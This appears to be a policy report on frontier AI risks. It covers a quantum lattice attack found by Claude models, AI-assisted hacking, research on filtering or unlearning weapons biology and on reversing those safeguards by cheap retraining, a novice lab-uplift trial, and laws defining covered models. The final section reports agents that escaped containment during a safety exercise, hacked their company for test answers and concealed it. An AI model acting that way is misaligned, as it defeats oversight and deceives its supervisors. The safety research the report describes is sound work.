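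Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic published research in which unreleased Claude models found a theoretical quantum attack on structured lattices. The attack runs in "quasi-polynomial" time, so making the problem bigger adds much less protection than cryptographers had thought.

Suppose, for illustration, that a system of size 1,024 takes $2^{100}$ steps to break. If the number of steps grows exponentially with size, doubling the size squares the number of steps, to $2^{200}$. If the number of steps instead grows as $2^{(\log_2 n)^2}$, where $n$ is the size, doubling the size raises it only to $2^{121}$.

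The new attack does not break the systems people are adopting. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), some of whose members saw the results two weeks before publication, assessed the two main American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that at the sizes in use, the attack needs vastly more computation than the best older attacks, which are already far from practical. It also needs a large quantum computer. The group expects researchers to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will make real systems any easier to break.

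Anthropic also reported finding no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Other results in the same collection strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. CIRG welcomed the research and advised organisations to continue the move to post-quantum systems, choose the highest security level they can, and make it easy to replace one system with another. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple and OpenAI joined the US National Security Agency (NSA) in urging a fast move.

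The same mathematical work therefore produced both a possible weapon and advice on defending against it. It would be hard to build a model that was good at advanced mathematics but bad at code-breaking. Anthropic's public model, Fable 5.2, recently finished a calculation about black holes that physicists had abandoned as too laborious. Like code-breaking, that takes long and careful mathematical reasoning. A classifier can block requests about encryption, but mathematicians also study lattices for reasons unrelated to encryption.

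In early December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Britain's cyber agency said the lattice results were separate from unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

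The companies replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but outsiders can't check this while the findings are secret.

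The request was narrow, since it covered one field of research at two companies and left their models on sale. A pause could give people time to replace weak encryption. A permanent one would be less useful, because other laboratories are also improving their models' mathematics and could make the same discoveries. Keeping a finding secret doesn't remove the ability that produced it, so the companies also need the new safeguards.

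### Attacks so far

Criminals were using AI to hack before Mythos Preview existed. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that a hacker had used Claude to help steal millions of Mexican government records on taxpayers and voters. The same month, Amazon disclosed that Russian hackers had used AI tools to get through more than 600 firewalls worldwide. Understanding AI cites both cases and describes Mythos Preview's test results as more impressive than either.

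On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

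This is good evidence that AI has increased the number of attacks, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the best models would be in criminal hands, because the companies have mostly limited those models to vetted users. The centre can also count only the attacks that somebody noticed. Its findings do suggest that the split between Fable and Mythos offers limited protection, because an attacker using an open model doesn't go through Anthropic's classifiers, and protection then depends on the people who run the targeted computers.

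AISI recommends ordinary security practices: installing updates regularly, controlling who has access, setting systems up securely and keeping thorough logs. Of these, AI makes installing updates harder, because a model that can write an exploit in half an hour leaves owners little time. Epoch AI expects that if Mythos-level ability became widely available, organisations would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

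## Attempts to remove weapons-related biology from AI models

Anthropic can keep most customers from using its models' hacking ability, but it has not removed that ability. Dangerous knowledge may be easier to separate from useful knowledge in biology, because someone planning a biological attack needs particular facts about particular organisms, and those facts appear in a small share of training text. A model trained without that text might still write software, teach school biology and help a doctor.

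If removal works, dangerous biology can be separated from a model's other abilities more completely than hacking can, because the developer leaves it out of the model instead of blocking access to it. That would matter most for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can switch off its classifiers. Anthropic's public models still contain the biology that their safeguards block.

### Training a model without the text

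In data filtering, developers remove text on dangerous subjects before they train a model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, some on all the text and some on filtered text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns.

The team's filter had two stages. A simple program first searched every document for terms from a list, which the team had compiled from about 24,000 documents on dual-use biology. About 92 per cent of the training documents contained few or none of these terms and were kept without further checks. A small AI classifier then read the rest and judged whether each one dealt with the unwanted subjects. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document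 the word list had caught, 8 to 9 per cent of the total.

The team tested the models on "proxy knowledge", fairly harmless facts that a person who understood the dangerous subjects would probably know, rather than on instructions for weapons. A public multiple-choice test of such facts already existed, but a model could score 46 per cent on it by always picking the longest of the four answers. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately and could not compare them.

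On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they also did worse than the unfiltered model, though a rival method lowered the score further. The team found no loss on tests of common sense, reading, or 53 school and university subjects outside biology.

Those general tests may have missed some damage. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier caught 98 per cent of the unwanted documents, only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were unwanted. More than half of what such a filter removes is harmless, and much of it is probably biology. The models were also weak by current standards, so they had little specialist knowledge to lose.

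### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone with an open-weight model can train it further on text they choose. Earlier safety methods usually failed after a few hundred steps of this retraining, where a step is one round of adjustments to the parameters. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on biology text for 10,000 steps, covering about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the models resisted far better than any model protected by the earlier methods. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid the rival method but had no effect on the filtered models.

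This is a big improvement, but 10,000 steps of retraining takes little computing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is a weak barrier, but they think the need for suitable text may be a stronger one. The collection they used for retraining and its test questions had cost more than $200,000 to make. Making a collection of truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise, though nobody knows how good the collection would have to be.

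A person can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, without retraining the model. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant summary came with the question. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text, stopped the models from using the summaries. But no combination of safeguards stopped an attack that used both retraining and supplied text.

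O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little if the user can already look up the answer. That is fair for these questions, which they designed to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary. The test showed that a filtered model can still use text it is given, but not whether it could work through a hundred technical papers and explain them to someone who couldn't follow them, which would be much more valuable help. Today's models routinely search the web and read what they find, so this limit matters more now than it did for the small models in the experiment.

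The team also suspects that filtering works only for some kinds of ability. Exact scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. But when other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Filtering is poorly suited to hacking, because the assumptions that create security flaws appear throughout ordinary code, and a filter that removed them would also remove much of what a model needs to learn programming.

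### Smaller cuts

Filtering out whole documents is imprecise, since harmless articles can contain dangerous sentences and dangerous articles can contain useful ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models, which had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous skills, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology.

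The researchers labelled the medical tokens in a sample of text and trained a small classifier on those labels. They then used the classifier to mark the medical tokens in all the training text. In one version, the marked tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, the researchers replaced each marked token with a blank.

The version with blanks worked better. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were discarded instead, the fraction was only about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology but no worse in other subjects. The model with blanks was also easier to train to refuse medical questions, apparently because it could distinguish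 familiar material from unfamiliar.

Every filter depends on correct labels, and nobody can label trillions of words perfectly. Shilov and colleagues tried to make mistakes less costly by letting the model read the unwanted text but confining what it learned to a few removable parameters. They call the method selective gradient masking, or SGTM, and it treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved parameters.
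- Text labelled as safe trains the model with the reserved parameters switched off, so that it learns to manage without them.
- Text with no clear label trains the whole model in the normal way.

At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The method can work even when some labels are missing, because once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes them too. In one test, the team tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled. The model learned as much from those 144 million Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would from fewer than 1 million.

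The main experiment removed biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At any level of general knowledge, SGTM left the model with less knowledge of biology than filtering did. The SGTM model also learned more about medicine and chemistry than a model trained on data that excluded those subjects as a precaution. Training with SGTM took about 5 or 6 per cent more computing to reach the same general performance. The team expects that SGTM, like filtering, would fail if someone supplied the model with the missing knowledge.

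Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to each layer of the model, one for each restricted subject. The output of a layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is what enters the layer, $E_1$ is the large shared core and each other $E_i$ is the module for one subject. The switch $m_i$ is 1 if a module is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on. When the model reads a virology paper during training, the virology module always learns from it and the core learns only some of the time. After training, the developer can turn each module on or off for each customer.

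The team built modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each of the four modules can be switched on or off, so one round of training gives 16 combinations, whereas filtering needs a separate model for each. GRAM came close to the results of separately filtered models at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

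In these results, a score of 1 on a subject means the model predicts text on that subject as well as a model trained on everything. A score of 0.6 means it does as well as that model did 60 per cent of the way through training. When the team labelled only half of the text, GRAM scored 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to lose, compared with 0.85 for filtering. GRAM clearly removed more, but a good deal of ability remained. Roland and colleagues think much of what remains in small models is general skill with language, which would help with any subject.

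The cybersecurity module provides little evidence about whether this method can remove hacking ability. The module learned from security research papers, while the core kept learning from ordinary code. Turning the module off made the model worse at predicting such papers, but the team did not test whether the model could still find a flaw in a program. They also warn that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, separating them cleanly may be impossible by any method.

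### Removal after training

All these methods require training the model from the beginning, which is very expensive for the largest models. Removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model would be cheaper. The usual approach, called unlearning, trains the model to do worse on dangerous text, but this tends to damage harmless knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Ronchetti (2026) calls this problem "concept bleeding" in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*.

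He gives three reasons for it. Harmful and harmless work in the same field use the same vocabulary. A model's early layers process both in much the same way, and the two separate only in later layers. A model stores more concepts than it has room to keep apart, so each parameter serves several, and changing one to weaken a concept weakens others. A model that has unlearned how to make a virus more dangerous may therefore also be worse at helping to design a vaccine.

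Ronchetti's remedy is to find out which parts of the model's internal activity the harmless work needs and to leave those parts alone. He runs harmless questions that closely resemble the dangerous ones through the model and records the main directions of the activity they produce. If the columns of $V$ are those directions, then

$$P = I - VV^{\top}, \qquad (\Delta W\,P)\,h = 0$$

for any activity $h$ that lies entirely along them. $\Delta W$ is the change that would make the model forget, and $P$ strips out the part of it that would affect the harmless work.

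The method reduced the share of harmful requests answered from 22.5 to 3.9 per cent in one model with 4 billion parameters, but only from 30.6 to 23.3 per cent in another of about the same size. Both models kept their full accuracy on the matched harmless questions. A second version of the method, which edits the model in one step, lowered one model's score on a test of hacking knowledge only from 41.1 to 39.1 per cent. The guarantee also covers only harmless work that resembles the sample questions, so it depends on how well those questions were chosen.

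| Method | When the developer acts | Largest model tested | How it stood up to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding documents (O'Brien and colleagues) | Before training | 6.9 billion parameters | Resisted up to 10,000 steps |
| Blanking out tokens (Rathi and Radford) | Before training | 1.8 billion | Took 13 times as much text to undo as a standard unlearning method |
| Reserved parameters, SGTM (Shilov and colleagues) | During training | 254 million | Took 350 steps to undo, against 50 for the same unlearning method |
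| Removable modules, GRAM (Roland and colleagues) | During training | 5 billion | Resisted a small attack about as well as filtering |
| Protected unlearning (Ronchetti) | After training | About 4 billion | Resisted 100 steps |

Step sizes differ between experiments, so the last column can't be used to rank methods across them. But where a team tested both kinds of method on the same model, keeping knowledge out or confining it from the start lasted much longer than removing it later. In the SGTM experiment, strict filtering and SGTM both took 350 steps to undo, so SGTM's advantages are the knowledge it keeps and its tolerance of missing labels.

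### Removing knowledge and removing reasoning

A model can give dangerous help by recalling a fact it has read or by working out an answer from general principles. The methods above are meant to prevent the first. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier detects text about a subject, which is not quite the same as text that makes a model better at it. Some of the most useful text may never mention the subject.

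In June 2026 Anthropic reported a test in which several AI models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Doctors use this kind of virus to carry gene therapies into cells. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished results, so no model could have memorised the answers. Anthropic had not trained its models for this task, but Mythos-class models beat protein language models, specialised systems that learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text.

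This result counts against the hope that a developer can keep a general-purpose AI model and leave out a small, well-marked piece of biology, because a skill useful for designing viruses appeared in models that nobody had trained for it, as hacking skill had. But the test was limited. Anthropic describes shell assembly as the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and predicting one trait falls far short of designing a working virus. The models had also presumably been trained on a lot of biology text, and a model trained without virology text might have failed.

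Maiwald and colleagues found nearly the opposite in the specialised systems. Developers usually release protein models with open weights, and some already leave viral data out of the training set as a precaution. To test this, the team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Among the unfiltered models, larger ones were much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Filtered models showed only 36 per cent of that improvement with size, but 99 per cent of the improvement on other proteins. When the team removed only some families of viruses, the models mostly lost ability on those families and could not make up the loss by learning from the others. Retraining on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, and most such sequences are in public databases.

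In small protein models, the ability depended on having the right data. The large general models could do the task without being trained on it, either because their training data included enough about viruses or because they could reason from the rest of biology and chemistry. Filtering out virology text would work in the first case but not the second. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to train a model of Mythos's size without that text and give it the same test.

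Anthropic had long used classifiers to block a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It was "no longer certain" that this was enough, because well-resourced groups might seek help with very risky research and models had become better at real scientific work. It therefore redirected most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. This is still targeted suspicion, but it now covers most requests in two sciences instead of a narrow set of weapons questions.

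Such a wide target also includes reasoning that is valuable in medicine. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had helped its protein designers do parts of their work about ten times faster. Nine of the 14 proteins they studied yielded strong drug candidates.

Current models still have a marked weakness in scientific judgement. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave five AI agents the records of real drug and genetics research up to the point where a laboratory had to choose its next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria for the choice the laboratory had made. The agents interpreted past experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge they needed, but they lacked a sense of which fact mattered. Matching one laboratory's decision is a strict standard, since another choice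 might also have been reasonable, and the test had only 20 tasks. But if judgement is the weak point, it is also what drug companies most want AI developers to improve, and filtering out virology text would not slow that improvement.

### From small models to large ones

The models in the filtering experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, and none could do the work that worries Anthropic. It is uncertain whether the results carry over to the most capable models, and there are good arguments on both sides.

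Encouragingly, Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model gains mostly general language skill from any text, while a larger one also learns the details of a subject, and a filtered model can't learn details it has never seen. The filter also became harder to undo as the protein models grew.

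But larger models can also learn more from fewer examples. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford therefore think filtering might become more effective as models grow to a certain size and then less effective, if a very capable model can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through, or from a few that a user supplies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists whether larger models need more extensive filtering as an unsolved question. It also raises the question of whether dangerous abilities can emerge from text that a filter has rightly passed as harmless, since language models can sometimes infer a general fact from scattered pieces of evidence.

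Labelling may get harder as well. Rathi and Radford used AI models to decide which words were medical, and those models were far more capable than the ones being trained. A company training the most capable model has no stronger model to do the labelling.

The viral-shell test adds to these doubts because, unlike the encouraging trends, it involved a frontier model. The trends measure how well models predict text or proteins from a subject left out of their training data, so they are weak evidence about a model that can reason for hours, use laboratory software and look things up. Filtering looks most useful for open-weight models of modest size, where no other safeguard lasts, and as one of several safeguards for larger models.

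### What novices achieved with AI in 2025

Removing knowledge from a model is worthwhile only if the knowledge would have helped someone cause harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best public measurement of such help. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory near Boston. Their five tasks together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type used in gene therapy.

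The team randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. At growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, but a gap that large could fairly easily arise by chance. AI users also tended to get further before failing, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, the team estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

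These figures rule out a very large effect in that setting, but not a moderate one. The team had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the central tasks, but so few did that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants also had advantages that an attacker may not have, as they worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one project. However, they could not study at home or ask anyone for help, as an attacker could.

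The more serious problem is that the trial used models from mid-2025, which are now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Many people took the trial as evidence that laboratory work depends on "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people learn through practice and cannot easily get from text. If that were the whole explanation, better models would make little difference.

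Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' conversations with the models and found another reason. The models had often given wrong advice, including the wrong materials and the wrong method for one of the tasks. A 2026 model got both right. The models' errors were thus part of the barrier in 2025, and that part has shrunk. More accurate advice may still not lead to more finished experiments, and only another laboratory trial can measure whether it does.

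The trial also tested only beginners. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained scientists get more from AI because they can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer. Anthropic had well-resourced groups in mind when it blocked most biology. Those groups could hire trained scientists, and we can't estimate from a trial of beginners how much a current model would help them.

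## Laws that treat general AI ability as the danger

Anthropic decides which requests its classifiers block. A government that wants to make such choices by law has to define which AI systems the law covers, and lawmakers have mostly done this by a model's size or capability. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, the European Union's AI Act of 2024, and a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 all take this approach. Their consequences for developers range from having to file a report to going to prison.

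The differences are easiest to see by applying each law to the same systems:

- Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's current public model.
- A small open-weight chatbot with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, about the size of the smallest Llama 3 model that Meta released in 2024.
- A protein language model with 3 billion parameters, the largest size that Maiwald and colleagues trained. It can help a biologist choose mutations but can't hold a conversation.

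### Counting operations

All three laws rely partly on training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers perform while training a model. A common approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. For every token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

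Training the small chatbot therefore took 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. To reach even 10²³ operations, the protein model would need about 5.6 trillion training tokens, several times more than developers of such models usually use. Anthropic has not published a figure for Fable 5.2, but training a model that capable very probably took more than 10²⁶ operations.

### The 2023 executive order

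Biden's order applied to a "dual-use foundation model". It defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses, that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples were making it much easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting flaws automatically; and escaping human control through deception.

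Models met the definition "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" against misuse. Under this clause, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 would count as the same dangerous model, because only their safeguards differ. Disregarding safeguards is reasonable when they are classifiers, which stop working if someone steals the model or finds a way around them.

The clause is harder to apply to data filtering. A model that never learned virology does not "exhibit" the dangerous ability, but the order also covered models that people could easily modify to exhibit it. Retraining a filtered model takes little computing, though it may require text that is hard to obtain. The order did not define "easily", so a developer that had filtered out virology data might still have had to report the model.

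The order required these developers only to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of their safety tests. They did not need permission to train or release anything. Until the Commerce Department wrote a technical definition, this reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No publicly known model had reached that level by October 2023.

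A lower threshold of 10²³ operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as proteins or DNA. The drafters evidently recognised that a specialised biology model could be worrying with a thousandth of the computation. The 3-billion-parameter protein model would probably still have fallen below the threshold. ESM3, a 98-billion-parameter protein model announced by EvolutionaryScale in 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train and would have been covered.

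President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule the previous September but never completed it.

### The European category

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is based on generality. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission added that a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

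The Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as "capabilities that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. The definition does not mention weapons or hacking, so a model about as capable as the best ones would qualify even if all of them were harmless. A dangerous model could also stop meeting the definition once newer models surpass it, while remaining just as dangerous.

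A fixed number partly solves that second problem. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a smaller general-purpose model based on its test results or number of users.

Companies that provide these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce any systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to bring models they were already selling into compliance. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies do not need the Commission's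 approval to release a model.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lists four dangers that companies should always examine: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. The European rules thus select models by their general ability but direct much of the testing at particular abilities, so they are more targeted in practice than the definition suggests.

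Fable 5.2 almost certainly falls into the systemic-risk group. The small chatbot counts as a general-purpose model, but its training computation is about one-fourteenth of the 10²⁵ threshold. If its developer releases it under a free and open licence, the Act waives most of the documentation requirements. The protein model cannot do a wide range of tasks, so it is not covered however much computing its developer uses, and the Commission could not add it to the systemic-risk group even if it turned out to be dangerous.

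### What a computing threshold misses

Computing thresholds have a practical advantage because a company can estimate the computing before training starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's dangerous abilities until the model exists. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds for this reason in 2024, as a first filter for choosing which models to examine. They did not think a threshold should decide what safety measures a model needs.

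The measure is weak because it ignores what a model has learned. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models took about the same amount of computing to train, yet only the unfiltered ones had learned the dangerous biology. A company could train a very large model for translation and office work, leave virology and security research out of the training data, and still exceed 10²⁵ operations.

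A small amount of computing can also greatly change how dangerous a model is. O'Brien and colleagues retrained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on about 300 million tokens of biology, which by the formula above took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly 1/800,000 of the European threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally counts as its new provider only if the retraining took more than a third as much computing as the original training.

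Training thresholds also leave out the computing used to run a finished model. In AISI's simulated break-ins, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the institute's limit on computing, so an attacker with more computing could do quite a bit more with the same model than one with less.

Specialised systems can be dangerous at a tiny fraction of these sizes. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had changed their drug-discovery software, which normally penalised toxic molecules, to reward toxicity. In less than six hours on the company's own server, it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The team made none of them, and designing a molecule is much easier than producing it. But such a program would fall far below all the general thresholds, and the American order's lower threshold covered biological sequences,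 not chemistry.

General ability predicts some dangers better than others. Hacking skill seems to grow with general ability, so a law that covers the most capable models will probably cover the ones best at hacking. A single threshold works less well for specialised biology, where skill depends more on the training data.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill on 23 September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. It would also ban systems that have any of several "precursor" traits.

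According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Three weeks earlier, the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had described a wider definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It included any system that could "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

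Current models might well have met the earlier test. The later test is harder to meet but vague. Companies would need to know whether "human" means an average person or an expert, and which tasks count.

The pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the same figure as in the European Act. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that level by mid-2025. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, Stan reports, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

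The ban on precursor traits has the widest reach. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill as covering any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and listing six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development, and another is hacking. Roll Call adds the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, even for use only inside a company.

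The pause would very probably cover Fable 5.2 because of its size, and its hacking ability alone seems enough for the precursor ban to apply. Anthropic's classifiers would make little difference, because the ban prohibits possessing such a system as well as offering it to customers.

The small chatbot falls below the size covered by the pause, but it could still have a precursor trait, because those traits do not depend on size. Even a small model can write a convincing lie when a user asks for one. If that counts as a capacity to deceive humans, a student who keeps the chatbot on a laptop would possess a banned system. A court might well require more, such as deceiving people without being asked.

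The bill could cover the protein model if the model helped someone design a biological weapon. It is the only one of the three laws that would clearly target a dangerous ability in a small, specialised tool. But the bill describes precursors as traits that could lead to superintelligence, and better predictions about viral proteins do not obviously lead there.

| System | 2023 US order (revoked) | EU AI Act | 2026 US bill (not law) |
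|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Covered: report to the government | Covered: test, reduce risks, report incidents | Paused, and probably banned for its hacking ability |
| Small open-weight chatbot | Not covered | Light duties only | Not paused; possibly banned if it can "deceive" |
| Protein model, 3 billion parameters | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not paused; possibly banned if it gives weapons "uplift" |

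### Would the bill outlaw existing AI?

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would criminalize today's developers because of what later systems might do. Its best evidence comes from the bill's sponsors, who said in a press release that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits.

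Reason also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. People could argue about whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Reason points out that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

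The sponsors' press release makes it hard for a defender of the bill to argue that automating "the process" of research means automating all of it, which current models do not do. That reading also would not narrow the hacking trait. The list of banned traits also conflicts with the rest of the bill. If every model large enough to need a charter has a banned trait, the new department would have almost nothing to approve. Its officials would have to read the traits much more narrowly than the sponsors did, or the temporary pause would in effect be permanent.

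The penalties make this uncertainty more serious than the vague definition in Biden's order, where the worst result was an unnecessary report. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases. The criminal provisions cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer that knew its model might have a banned trait and went ahead anyway could face prosecution.

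### The sponsors' case for breadth

Sanders and Casar want a law that takes effect before anyone builds a system people cannot control. In a statement quoted by Stan, Sanders compared the AI race to driving towards a cliff, where the driver has to brake, not just slow down. He told reporters it was "fairly insane" that the industry did not know where AI might go next, and warned of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. Casar objected to relying on companies' voluntary commitments, saying that "is not how this works in any other industry."

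They could also point to the recent attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which Sanders' announcement mentioned. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company to find answers to their assignment. The agents tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. Existing models thus showed at least two of the bill's traits, hacking and deception.

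Some people in the industry agree with the sponsors. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in support of the bill that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome of the current path. Cappelletti reports that other current employees of AI companies also backed the bill.

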